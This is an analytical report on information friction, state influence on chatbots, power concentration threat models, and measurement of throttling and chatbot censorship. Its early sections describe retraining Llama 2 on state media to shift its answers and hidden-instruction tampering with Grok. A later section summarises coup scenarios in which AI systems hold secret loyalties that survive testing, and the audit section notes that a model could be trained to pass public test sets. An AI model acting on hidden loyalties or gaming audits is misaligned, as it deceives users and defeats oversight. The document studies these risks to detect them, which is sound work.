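A government can also influence a chatbot's answers through the training data, without giving the developer any orders. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, a *Nature* paper by Waight, Yang and colleagues, including Roberts, traces this influence in steps.

Developers train AI models on CulturaX, a public collection of web text. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64 percent, closely matched news that the Chinese state had scripted or coordinated. The share was 24 percent among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. Matches with state media were about 41 times as common as matches with Chinese Wikipedia.

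They then trained an open-weight model, Llama 2, further on such news. After only 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' account for general readers in Good Authority, gives an example: when asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the retrained one answered that China is a democracy. The experiment shows that state media can shift a model's answers, but it probably overstates how much this happens in a normal model, because recently added documents influence a model more than older ones.

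Commercial models show the pattern that this would produce. In 75 percent of comparisons, human raters judged the models' answers about Chinese leaders and institutions more favourable in Chinese than in English. In an example reported by the Associated Press, ChatGPT was asked whether China is a democracy and answered in English that it generally is not, but in Chinese that it depends on the definition. Across 37 countries, the less free the press was, the more answers in the local language favoured the government compared with answers in English. This is only a correlation, but it held when the researchers repeated the comparison with newer models. They found no evidence that any government had tried to influence chatbots this way.

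Chinese speakers abroad may therefore get answers shaped by censorship in China, even if they have never been there. Asking the same question in English would bring a more critical reply, but this is an extra step that people won't take if they don't know it makes a difference. The censorship is also hard to notice because the chatbot gives an answer instead of refusing.

The problem could be worse in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports that state media accounted for 17.8 percent of all Uyghur pages in a large web collection, and that government-controlled outlets published more than half of those. State media made up only 0.19 percent of English pages in 2025, but government-controlled outlets' share of English state-media pages rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. The last jump came mainly from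 independent broadcasters blocking the programs that collect web text, to protect their work from AI companies.

Li and colleagues also let four older models search state media before answering questions about disputed territories. The models' answers moved towards the claims of the country whose media they searched. Searching state media reduced the models' agreement with Wikipedia in eight of 16 set-ups and raised it in two. Searching Wikipedia raised agreement in seven of eight set-ups. Newer models may weigh their sources better, but nobody has repeated the test on them.

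There is good evidence that a chatbot's owner would struggle to change opinions secretly. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment that gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. With some of them, the chatbot argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their views had moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point in a hypothetical vote, whereas one openly persuasive conversation moved people by 21 points. The secret persuasion had little effect mainly because the chatbot had few chances to argue. The subject never came up for 40 percent of the users in that group.

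An AI can omit information without waiting for an opening, because the user raises the subject. But the omission affects only people who ask, and the experiment shows that ordinary users seldom bring up a given political topic. Those who do probably care more than average, and some will keep looking for the information. The experiment tested arguments, not omissions, so the size of an omission's effect is unknown.

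### The censor's toolkit

Alignment methods are techniques for making an AI system behave as its developers intend, and companies use them to shape what a chatbot refuses. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that the researchers who improve these methods are unintentionally building tools for censorship. A method that stops a model from explaining how to make a bomb can also stop it from describing a massacre, because the method doesn't depend on which subject is forbidden.

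They divide the methods by the stage at which a developer uses them:

1. Before training, the developer can remove texts from the data. This is expensive to change later, but it goes deepest, since a model can't repeat facts it has never met unless someone supplies them.
2. After the main training, the developer can reward preferred answers or train the model on examples of refusals. The changes become part of the model, although anyone with access to its weights may be able to train them away.
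3. While the model is running, the developer can give it hidden instructions or check its answers with a separate filter. This is cheap and quick to change but leaves what the model knows untouched.

Chinese authorities and companies appear to use all three. Companies filter politically sensitive text out of their training data. The internet regulator reportedly makes them prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. *Financial Times* journalists watched a Chinese chatbot write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

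A private owner can do similar things. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatment, apparently after someone changed its hidden instructions. Users noticed quickly because the subject was out of place, but a missing fact would have been much harder to spot.

Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop. They argue that without it, chatbots would be more useful to criminals, and AI systems that act with little supervision could do serious harm. They also consider the objection that a government can censor AI without alignment methods, for instance by blocking foreign models, as China does. Another objection is that courts and laws in democracies limit such abuse, though this is little help to people whose government controls the courts.

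A refusal alone doesn't show whether its purpose is safety or political censorship. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) treats political censorship as one kind of refusal among several, and doesn't study subtler forms such as selective framing. Comparing requests that differ only in the country, as Liu and colleagues did, makes it easier to tell the two purposes apart. If a model helps with a petition in Canada but refuses to help with the same petition in China, it can't be refusing because petitions are dangerous in general.

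The argument depends on how much a censor with crude methods would gain from better ones. Crude methods may be enough for simple friction, because a refusal that people can get round by rewording their request still stops those who don't care enough to try. But better methods would be more precise. The Chinese models refused a lot of harmless criticism, and a government that tolerates such criticism learns from it where people are unhappy. A more precise model could help people complain and refuse only to help them organise, and fewer users would notice the censorship.

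The same precision is valuable for safety because it would let a model answer a nurse's question about a lethal dose and still refuse to help a poisoner. Researchers probably couldn't publish a method that helps with safety but not with censorship. Stopping the research would deprive developers of this benefit, while censors would still have tools that work well enough to create friction.

### Obstacles set person by person

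A firewall puts roughly the same obstacle in front of everyone. An AI system that profiled people could vary the obstacle from person to person, by slowing one person's connection, pushing a page down in another's search results and sending a third person's application for extra checks.

The ten people who noticed a headline about a mayor's finances show why this could be effective. Six would wait at most two minutes for the article, two would wait at most four, and the last two would each wait at least 15. The first eight would wait at most 16 minutes between them. To make someone give up, the censor has to set a delay slightly longer than that person will accept.

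| Delay | Readers who give up | Total delay set for the ten | Wait for those who read the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 2 minutes for everyone | 6 | about 20 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Just over 4 minutes for everyone | 8 | about 40 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Set separately for the eight least patient | 8 | about 16 minutes | none |

Separate delays deter more people than the two-minute delay while slowing the site less. The two keenest readers, who would be most likely to complain or install a VPN, notice nothing. If a neighbour tells them the page wouldn't load, they can honestly reply that it opened at once, and she may blame her own phone.

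A real censor would have to guess how patient each person was. To be safe, he could double the eight delays, which would bring the total to 32 minutes, still less than the 40 needed to deter the same eight people with a uniform delay. If he had to make them two and a half times as long, the total would also be 40 minutes. His guesses would also fail in a crisis, when people who normally ignore the news suddenly want it.

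Profiling would also let the ruler in Heo and Zerbini's model keep his supporters from the news without deterring his opponents.

There is no public evidence that any government uses AI to set delays, rankings or paperwork according to how much each person will put up with. Governments have applied friction selectively in simpler ways, such as the red health codes in Zhengzhou and Iran's tiered internet access, but neither required predicting anyone's patience.

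Some of the parts needed to target friction at individuals exist. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems that governments use, including the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which Chinese police use in Xinjiang. They found that governments combine administrative records and use them for law enforcement and political punishment. Websites already rank content differently for each user. A government with both abilities could probably use its records to decide how content is ranked for each person, though this is an inference about what is possible. No cases are known, but that is only weakly reassuring, because such a system would leave less evidence than a firewall, which anyone can test from a single computer.

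### Automatic refusals

An office that wrongly rejects a claim saves money and loses little. The applicant has to find out what went wrong, collect documents and appeal before a deadline. Automation lets the office issue more rejections without hiring more staff, while each appeal takes the applicant as long as before.

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a computer system that could find people guilty of fraud without an official looking at the case. It searched for mismatches in claimants' records and sent claimants questions, often through online accounts they no longer checked. If they didn't answer, the system could treat that as a sign of fraud. Those found guilty had to repay their benefits, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.

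The agency later reviewed its fraud findings up to August 2015. About 40,000 had come from the computer alone, and 85 percent of them were wrong. Staff had taken some part in about 22,600 others, of which 44 percent were wrong. Human involvement may have helped, although staff may also have handled different kinds of cases. The 44 percent error rate shows that the cases involving staff were not checked carefully either.

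MiDAS was much simpler than current AI, which might read the same records more accurately, so its error rate doesn't predict how often current AI would make wrong accusations. But better AI would not remove the incentive to leave errors alone. The agency gained money from a wrong accusation unless the accused person managed to challenge it, so it had little reason to look for its own mistakes.

Few people challenge a rejection, even when they have a good chance of winning. In 2023, insurers running private plans under Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, refused about 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients and doctors appealed only 11.7 percent of the refusals, but 81.7 percent of those appeals wholly or partly succeeded.

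The uncontested refusals were probably justified more often than the contested ones, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. But if even a fifth of them were wrong, about 177 people in every 1,000 would have gone without an approval they should have had, nearly twice as many as won an appeal. Humans made many of these decisions, so the figures show how rarely people appeal and don't measure the effect of AI.

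An official who signs off on each decision won't necessarily prevent such errors. Sania and colleagues found that staff who don't follow the rules for checking a system can make human oversight meaningless. If a clerk has to review 400 automated rejections in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each, and approving a rejection is quicker than reopening the case.

Neither case had a known political purpose. Another inference is that a government could use an automated system to refuse its critics more often than other people, and that this would be harder to prove than the misuse of the health codes if the system also made many innocent mistakes.

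### AI that removes friction

Applicants can also use AI. A chatbot can translate an official letter, explain which documents they need, fill in most of a form and draft an appeal in minutes. This reduces the work of learning the rules and complying with them, which makes up much of an administrative burden, though it may do less for the stress. In Arkansas, a chatbot could have told a shop assistant that her job counted towards the Medicaid work requirement, and an AI agent with access to her payslips could have filed her report every month.

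It would have helped only if she had known to ask, and many people there had never heard of the rule. Reading is similar. AI can instantly translate a foreign newspaper, which helps people who know only Chinese, but most of the Beijing students with free access ignored foreign news even when a Chinese edition was available. AI helps most when people already want something but find it too much trouble to get.

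Whether people get help also depends on who controls the model. The same chatbot can make one action easier and another harder, as Kimi did with the two petitions. A government that approves all chatbots could have them fill in tax returns correctly but deflect questions about suing an official. People would gladly use such a chatbot and might be less likely to look for another. Russia's state-backed messenger, Max, has a similar appeal.

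Where people can choose among competing models, a user who is refused by one can switch to another, so a company that refuses too much risks losing customers. AI will probably help citizens more in those countries, and help the ruler more where he licenses the models and runs the government offices. This is a judgement about incentives, since no study has compared the two effects.

Open-weight models reduce the ruler's control once people have downloaded them, but the models can still have restrictions built in. The two small models that Liu and colleagues tested refused 37 percent of requests about China and 22 percent of the same requests about other places. A skilled user can train away many refusals but can't easily restore facts that the developer left out of the training data. Running a good model also takes a decent computer and some knowledge, so the people best able to do it may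 be much like the people who already use VPNs.

When AI makes applying easier, offices can respond by adding hurdles. Suppose again that a procedure has six steps and nine in ten people complete each one, so that 53 percent finish. If AI raises the rate at each step to 98 percent, 89 percent finish. The office now has far more applications to handle, including some from people who don't qualify. It adds two steps that AI can't do, such as an interview and a visit to have papers stamped, and eight in ten people complete each of these.

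| Applicants | Finish the old procedure | Finish with the two new steps |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 53% | 34% |
| With AI | 89% | 57% |

People with AI end up only slightly better off than everyone was at the start, and people without it end up much worse off. The office may only want to shorten its queue, but the new steps will be hardest for applicants who live far away or can't take a day off work.

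## How control by friction could lead to concentrated power

An office that adds an interview to its procedure gets a shorter queue, which is a long way from unchecked power. Friction can help someone gain that kind of power only if it slows down the people who would otherwise stop them. A threat model for this has five steps:

1. An actor gains an advantage that others could still take away, such as control of the body that approves election candidates, or an AI system far better than anyone else's.
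2. Friction and flooding delay the moment when the public understands what has happened.
3. Fewer people coordinate, because fewer know about it and those who do find it harder to act.
4. Courts, legislatures and the press respond late or not at all.
5. By then, the advantage has become hard to reverse.

A small group can hold a great deal of power for a while and then lose it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the usual means of correction fail. Here the explanation is that friction delays them, which matters most when there is a deadline.

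In a hypothetical example, a president puts the electoral commission under his own office 12 months before an election. Journalists take two months to find out, opposition groups take three more to prepare a challenge, and a court takes six more to rule, so the ruling comes one month before the vote. If slow replies to records requests, a confusing filing procedure and a flood of petitions to the court each add a month, the ruling comes two months after the vote. Even if the president loses the case, he has already won the election and can appoint the next judges, without having silenced anyone.

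The evidence is weaker for each later step. Experiments show that small obstacles keep people from getting information, but there is much less evidence that they prevent protests or lawsuits. The cases from China, Russia and Iran don't show the whole sequence, because those governments already faced few checks on their power. The last two steps are therefore mostly forecasts.

AI could make the final step more lasting. Stead and Hobbs point out that if AI systems did the work of generals, officials and ordinary employees, none of these people could put much pressure on a ruler by refusing to cooperate.

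### Who could use the pathway

The cases of friction described so far suggest three kinds of actor that could follow this pathway.

| Actor | What it already controls | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling party | Laws, ministries and often state media | Officials who comply and courts that are slow or friendly |
| Government agency | One network or procedure, such as a licensing system | Legal cover, and superiors who approve or don't notice |
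| AI or platform company | Rankings, chatbot answers and data about users | Users who can't easily switch, and a government that doesn't intervene |

A ruling party is in the best position to gain power through friction, because it can combine many small obstacles and change the law when one of them fails. An agency can target people very precisely, as officials did when they turned depositors' health codes red, but its superiors can punish it if the public notices. An agency is more likely to help someone else gain power than to gain much itself.

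A company can have its chatbot deflect questions about the company, but most users will never ask such questions. The company would have more influence if judges and journalists relied on its AI to summarise documents and choose what they read. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that narrow groups like these may be more important checks on power than the public as a whole.

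### How small losses add up

Suppose 1,000 people would object to the president's takeover of the electoral commission. To act, they have to notice the change, understand why it matters, find others who object, agree on a plan and turn up. If a fifth of those remaining drop out at each step, 328 turn up. If friction doubles the loss at each step to two-fifths, only 78 turn up, even though each step stops fewer than half of the people who reach it.

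This calculation assumes that people who have got through four steps are as likely to give up at the fifth as anyone was at the first. In reality, the least interested people leave early and the rest are more determined. If the same 200 people would have given up at any of the five steps, 800 would turn up. With losses of a fifth, the true number is probably between 328 and 800.

### A protest that depends on one person

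People who get that far may still wait to see what others do. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, modeled this by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must join before she will. Thresholds differ because people differ in what they hope to gain and what they fear. A larger crowd makes the police less likely to arrest any one member.

If 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 starts protesting alone. The person with threshold 1 sees her and joins, the person with threshold 2 sees two protesters and joins, and eventually all 100 are protesting.

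Now suppose the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. The first person still protests, but everyone else is waiting for at least two protesters, so nobody joins her. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Someone who saw the two squares would probably conclude, wrongly, that the first crowd was angry and the second was content.

Friction could easily cause such a change. If the nearest metro station is closed and the second person has to walk an extra mile, she may want more people to be protesting before she joins. Flooding could do the same by hiding the first protester, and an AI swarm posing as indifferent neighbours could make the crowd seem less willing to protest than it is.

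The effect depends on whose threshold rises. If the person with threshold 50 moves to 51, 50 people still protest. A government would therefore gain most by deterring the people who join early, but these tend to be the most committed, and friction deters them least. Friction is more likely to deter people who are only mildly interested and would join later, which would keep a protest small without preventing it.

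Small changes spread over many people can also be decisive. Fontanari (2026), in *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, studied crowds with a single instigator. In one version, the share of people who would join once a fraction x of the crowd had joined is

F(x) = x^α,

where a higher α means a more reluctant crowd. In a very large crowd, everyone ends up joining if α is below 1, and almost nobody does if it is above 1. At α = 0.9, 12.6 percent of people would join once a tenth of the crowd had. At α = 1.1, 7.9 percent would. A modest rise in reluctance can therefore turn a mass protest into nothing. The jump depends on the mix of people, however. When Fontanari added more people who would join only near the end, participation changed gradually instead.

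### What the threshold model leaves out

In the basic model, everyone can see everyone else, nobody goes home, and the police never arrive. Granovetter acknowledged that people pay more attention to friends than to strangers, and when he gave friends extra weight in simulations, even the unbroken crowd most often ended with only one protester.

Protests can also fail by chance. If 100 people gather at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds for joining, there is a 37 percent chance that nobody starts and a further 14 percent chance that one person starts but nobody joins. About half of such protests would fail without any interference, so a failed protest is poor evidence that friction worked.

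The model also assumes that people follow their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let people depart from their thresholds at random about 3 percent of the time. They simulated crowds of 100 whose thresholds averaged 25 and varied just enough for the outcome to be finely balanced. Only a quarter of the crowds reached nearly full participation when people followed their thresholds exactly, but all of them did within about 25 rounds when the randomness was added, because someone who joined too early could fill a gap in the sequence of thresholds.

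A censor therefore can't rely on one gap to hold back a large crowd that is fairly willing to act and has time to wait. He would have to keep creating new gaps or stop people from seeing each other, as an internet shutdown does. Small groups are easier to stop. In groups of ten, randomness helped much less, and the outcome stayed unpredictable. Many checks on power begin with a group of about that size, such as the founders of a newspaper or the plaintiffs in a lawsuit.

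### Checks that exist only on paper

A country can lose its checks on power while keeping its constitution. Hadshar described a future United States that still holds elections, but where small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by big technology companies. Nobody has a job, so voters back whoever offers the most generous state payments. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what people read and believe.

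Hadshar expects that some powerful people would create confusion and distraction on purpose. Very fast technological change could also confuse people without anyone intending it. She presents this as a possibility and accepts that better AI tools for checking facts might prevent it.

Research on existing AI systems gives some support to the idea of empty checks. Sania and colleagues use the term "symbolic safeguards" for accountability procedures that nobody really enforces. They found features that enable authoritarian practices in democracies as well as autocracies. When several organisations share a system, each can say that another is responsible, so someone with a complaint has to go from office to office.

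Friction could matter more when combined with other routes to power. The 80,000 Hours profile describes a loop in which a confused public makes it easier for powerful people to grow rich and take over institutions. Their wealth buys political influence, and control of the institutions lets them confuse the public further.

Power could also become concentrated without anyone planning it. In the threat model called "gradual disempowerment", set out by Jan Kulveit, Nora Ammann and others, people lose influence because institutions need them less and less as AI takes over their work. AI systems may end up with the power instead of a human elite. Hadshar thinks this overlaps heavily with power concentration, and says she separates the two mainly to keep the analysis simple. Friction can come from impersonal forces, which proponents of gradual disempowerment emphasize more, or from deliberate plans,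 which people who study power grabs emphasize more.

### Before and after a coup

A coup is much faster and relies on force. In its report on AI-enabled coups, Forethought names three developments that would make one easier:

- AI systems that replace soldiers or officials could be loyal to one leader instead of the law.
- Developers could give AI systems secret loyalties that survive testing.
- A few people could have sole access to AI that is better than any human at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

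All three depend on AI far more capable than any that existed when Forethought published the report in April 2025. Friction works with tools that governments already have, but it can't give anyone command of an army. The two could still work together, although the links below are untested inferences.

A head of state planning a coup might first need to get the armed forces to adopt AI systems that obey him personally. An auditor, a journalist or a member of parliament could expose this by asking how the systems settle conflicting orders. If the answers take a year and run to 10,000 pages, the army may already be using the systems by the time anyone has read them. Forethought notes that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could have every opposition donor's tax return checked in detail, which would be legal in many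 places and exhausting for the donors.

A few hours' delay may be enough to help a coup succeed. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. According to Forethought, some needed only a few battalions, and coups often succeed because their success looks certain. An officer who can't reach other units, and sees only announcements of victory, may decide that resistance is pointless. A slow phone network could contribute to that decision even if it recovered by the evening.

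Once in power, the new rulers could use friction to avoid creating martyrs. Arresting the founder of a protest movement may attract sympathy, while repeatedly losing her application for a meeting hall probably won't.

### Would a crisis break the pattern?

Friction fails when people suddenly care, as the rush to VPNs during the Wuhan lockdown showed. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026), a review of research on sudden change, explains that in threshold models, low participation can look stable until a critical mass joins, and can then spread rapidly. Someone who relied on friction would seem to need years without a disaster, a war or a scandal.

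One reply is that crises also help rulers. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) notes that states have used pandemics and security threats to expand their authority through emergency measures that bypass democratic checks. Forethought warns that governments may deploy AI with little scrutiny during a war or disaster. A ruler can also switch to a shutdown or arrests for a few weeks, as Iran did, and then return to friction.

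These replies work for governments but not for companies, which can't declare an emergency or shut down a national network. Even for governments, the replies imply that friction alone isn't enough to stay in power. Friction makes ordinary years easier for a government and means it needs force less often.

### Would rivals leak?

Powerful people lose when someone else gains unchecked power, and they are well placed to notice. They also have staff, money and a strong motive, so a slow website won't stop them. The emails from Zhanggong and the cyberattack on the developer of Russia's call-up register show that even obscure offices can't count on secrecy.

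A secret is easier to keep when fewer people know it. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 2 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The secret has a 36 percent chance of lasting the year if 50 people know it, and a 90 percent chance if five do. AI could therefore make leaks less likely by replacing staff who would otherwise know the secret.

A leak also has to change what people do. Harris and Topaz (2026), in *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades*, distinguish two ways people follow their colleagues. If officials go along because they assume the others have good reasons, a little public information can stop them. In Harris and Topaz's own model, officials give in to pressure from rules and peers, and those who start doing harm never stop, so information that arrives afterwards can't undo the harm.

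Rivals may also fail to act on what they know. Hadshar suggests that they could be distracted by other urgent problems, mistake a permanent loss of power for ordinary corruption, or be bought off. She points out that elites already neglect other serious risks to themselves. These reasons are plausible, but no one has measured how often they apply. The pathway remains seriously vulnerable to leaks wherever several powerful groups still compete, because a few informed rivals can go to court or withhold money without first convincing the public.

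### Do computers, money and weapons matter more?

The sociologist Michael Mann divides the sources of power into ideological, economic, military and political. Friction mainly affects what people know and whether they can organise, and it does not provide economic or military resources such as factories or drones.

AI may concentrate economic and military power much more directly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the possibility of someone taking over an automated army through hacking or hidden instructions, or of even a group outside the state building one from scratch. A few companies already dominate AI computing. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia accounted for 83 percent of AI chip sales by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

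This objection is largely right about where the power would come from, but companies and governments usually need permission to acquire such things. A merger needs approval, a data centre needs a permit, and an army has to justify what it buys. In a fictional scenario in the 80,000 Hours profile, a president proposes to block a merger between two AI companies. Economic models produced by a council that relies on one company's AI predict collapse, citizens' personal AI advisers defend the merger, and the proposal "dies quietly". The companies' power comes from their AI, but they keep that power because nobody manages to use the existing checks.

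If one company gained an overwhelming lead in AI within weeks, friction would have little time to affect anything. For this reason, Hadshar thinks people's ability to understand events matters more if AI develops slowly.

### Does friction only help those already in power?

China, Russia and Iran all used friction to protect governments that were already in office. Friction suits incumbents because a group must control a network, a procedure or a popular service before it can slow it down. For example, an outsider can flood a complaints office with fake letters but can't add a step to its complaint form.

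The pathway therefore fits a coup by outsiders badly, and fits much better what political scientists call backsliding, in which an elected leader gradually removes checks on his power. In extreme cases, the leader ends up dissolving the legislature. A leader who begins with a free press and independent courts, and ends with neither, has gained a great deal of power while holding the same office. For such a leader, preserving power and gaining it are largely the same, because each check he delays past its deadline leaves him with more power.

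## Which measurements would reveal it

People who want to stop a leader from delaying every check on his power need to notice the delays early. But any slow-loading page, refusal or lost form can have an innocent explanation. Master and Spafford (2026) point out that this makes throttling harder for researchers to detect.

One incident therefore proves little, and the best evidence comes from comparing things that should behave alike unless someone is interfering. If ageing Google equipment had caused YouTube's slowdown in Russia, as officials said, the machines would have failed at different times and to different degrees. But a developer known as ValdikSS found that ordinary connections in Moscow played YouTube at 128 kilobits per second almost everywhere, without brief bursts of higher speed, according to Meduza's *Russian authorities inform local Internet service providers that most YouTube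 access is now capped* (2024).

### Detecting a slow website

Volunteers in about 170 countries run the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI) app, which tries to open a list of websites and times each stage of the connection. One stage is the handshake, in which the user's device and the website set up encryption. The developer bassosimone explains in *OONI throttling experiment* that a handshake with a given site always involves roughly the same amount of data, so its duration works as a small speed test.

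OONI's *Throttling of Social Media in Türkiye During Protests* shows how analysts use these times. On March 19, 2025, Turkish police detained Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and President Erdoğan's main rival. Protests began that day, and users reported that social media had become slow. The analysts tested this for Twitter in four steps:

1. They collected handshake times for twitter.com on each Turkish network from March 10 to 30. The times jumped on March 19 and 20, especially on two networks, one of which belongs to the country's largest provider.
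2. They identified the blocks of internet addresses that twitter.com used most.
3. They found 19 unrelated sites in the same blocks, including Vimeo and Quora, that volunteers had tested on the largest provider's network that month.
4. They compared the times, and found that handshakes with Twitter took much longer than handshakes with the other sites.

A congested link would have slowed all 20 sites. The pattern returned on September 8, after police clashed with opposition supporters. OONI was less sure about TikTok, because volunteers had made too few tests of other sites that shared its addresses.

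Twitter's servers could also have been at fault, though that should have affected every Turkish network. Xue, Ramesh and colleagues (2021), in *Throttling Twitter*, ruled out this explanation in Russia by removing Twitter's servers from the test. They recorded the traffic produced by downloading an image from Twitter, then replayed the recording between computers in Russia and a server at their university. The speed settled at 130 to 150 kilobits per second. As a control, they replayed the recording with its contents scrambled, so that equipment along the route could not recognise Twitter's name, and the throttling did not occur. Both replays sent the same amount of data between the same computers, so something on the route must have been reacting to the content.

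A steady speed is a clue that someone is deliberately limiting traffic. According to bassosimone, such a cap tends to hold traffic at a predictable speed, while congestion makes speeds vary, often with the time of day.

The Record's *Academics* links the Russian study to Censored Planet, a project that *Pathfinder* (2024) describes as combining several techniques to run synchronised tests. When Xue and colleagues published their study, such platforms were routinely used to test for blocked sites but could not yet monitor throttling, so the team had to build the replay test for the study.

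### When the whole network is slow

Comparing websites doesn't help if a government slows everything at once. Measurement Lab (M-Lab) offers a speed test that sends as much data as possible between a user's computer and an M-Lab server for ten seconds. In *Dimming the Internet*, Anderson (2013) used results from Iran to look for periods when typical speeds fell, or delays and data losses rose, compared with the past. If someone ran several tests in a period, Anderson kept only the best result, to avoid mistaking a few bad readings for throttling.

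Sanctions, sabotage and a weak economy can also slow a country's internet. Comparing networks within the country can help distinguish these causes from political ones. Internews' *Throttling is a notoriously difficult occurrence to measure. Why?* gives the example of a country where every network performs badly except the government's own.

Outage monitors can miss this kind of throttling. IODA, a project at Georgia Tech, sends short messages called pings to devices around the world and checks whether they respond. Devices on a throttled network still respond, but more slowly. IODA's *Shining a Light on the Slowdown* describes a change that lets the system also track how long responses take and how many go missing. Iran alone produces more than 4.3 billion response times a day, so IODA has to store summaries.

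### What network tests miss

OONI's method is designed to detect slowdowns of ten times or more. A government that made a news site three times slower could drive away many readers without reaching that threshold. Analysts also need many measurements from the same network to establish that a site is being slowed.

The tests also cover only the sites on a list. In *Geedge Cases*, Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026) checked the standard lists against leaked files from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells censorship software in China and to customers in countries such as Pakistan, Myanmar and Ethiopia. Hacktivists published the files in September 2025. The researchers extracted almost 7 million working domain names and tested them from China, Pakistan, Myanmar and Algeria. Of the censored domains they found in the leak, 298,955 (93.7 percent) appeared in neither of the two lists most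 used in censorship research.

The 94 percent figure doesn't measure how much political censorship researchers overlook, because the files included a list of pornographic sites and the addresses of many VPN servers, and the researchers haven't yet sorted the censored domains by subject. The shorter lists are also more efficient. China censored 41 percent of the 589 sites on a list curated by the research group Citizen Lab, but 3 percent of the leaked domains. Volunteers also can't test 7 million sites on their phones. Still, a censor could block an obscure local site for years without any volunteer testing it. The study looked for blocking, so the number of throttled sites missing from the lists is unknown.

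The leak may also help researchers recognise the firewall in other countries by showing how it behaves. Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026) examined the company's code in *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*.

Automated tests also raise false alarms. *ICLab* (2019) re-examined 12,506 suspicious web responses that OONI's volunteers had collected in August and September 2018 and classified only 3,201 of them as censorship. ICLab is a competing platform and may have missed some real cases. OONI now confirms a block automatically only if it recognises a known block page or a false address associated with censorship.

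Delays set separately for each person would be the hardest to find. The volunteers who test their connections may not be the people a government wants to slow down, and a few slow connections would barely change the average. Researchers would need measurements from likely targets, such as opposition organisers, and from similar people on the same networks whom the government has no reason to slow down.

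### A repeatable audit of a chatbot

Outsiders can question a chatbot as often as they can afford, so they don't need its owner's records. A useful audit would have five parts:

1. Write matched requests about several governments, as Liu and colleagues did. They covered 18 political topics, kept the versions almost equal in length, and added 12 non-political requests.
2. Check for general caution. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) compares how models handle harmless claims and 50 factual claims critical of China. Claude Opus 5 complied with 83 percent of the critical claims and 70 percent of the harmless ones, so it was cautious about politics in general and did not protect China in particular.
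3. Ask in several languages and from several countries. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, collected more than 700,000 replies from 15 models, using 13 languages and 12 locations, and found that moderation varied substantially from place to place.
4. Test both the public website and the interface for software developers. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, found systematic differences in moderation between the two. Developers' interfaces are easier to test automatically, but most people use the website.
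5. Use many different requests and repeat each one. Repetition shows how much a model's answers vary by chance, and different requests show whether a result depends on the wording.

Testing a model with too few requests can give misleading results. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026), a first test with eight requests per condition suggested that many models treated China differently from other countries, but with 32 per condition, the effect remained in only a few Chinese models. A model that refuses none of eight requests could still have a true refusal rate as high as 31 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level, while the limit is 9 percent if it refuses none of 32.

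Counting refusals misses slanted answers as well as deflections. In one model family Frank tested, refusals fell from 25 percent to zero over three generations while the answers moved closer to the Chinese government's account.

To measure omissions, an auditor could, before seeing any answers, list ten facts that a full answer should contain, such as the date of a protest and the number of deaths. Suppose the answers include eight of the ten facts on average for events abroad but only four for events in the developer's own country. The model may have less information about the domestic events, which the auditor can test by asking about each missing fact directly. If the model then answers correctly, it had the information and left it out.

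People need to check this scoring, because Frank found that AI judges reported political evasion two to three times as often as human raters did. AI judges do better on simpler questions. In Liu and colleagues' study, AI reviewers and human coders agreed closely on which of 480 replies were refusals.

The audit should also run on a fixed schedule. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* describes AI Watchman, a system that asks models every two weeks to repeat text from the same 3,121 Wikipedia pages. The researchers used the same version of each page every time, so a lasting change in refusals must come from the company's system. In August 2025, for example, GPT-4.1 began refusing much more material related to Israel, and the researchers could not tell why.

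Some refusals had mundane causes. In GPT-4.1's first run, 103 of 166 refusals cited the length of the text. When the researchers later shortened such texts and tried again, the model accepted some of them. AI Watchman detects refusals by searching for stock phrases, so a model that starts refusing in new words could appear to have become more open. Since the test set is public, a company could also train its model to pass, but auditors can guard against this by keeping some requests secret.

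### Records of delay and denial

For official procedures, most of the evidence is in the files of the office that runs them. The useful figures are waiting times and the shares of applications left unfinished, applications denied, denials appealed, and appeals that succeed. Each should be broken down by region and type of applicant.

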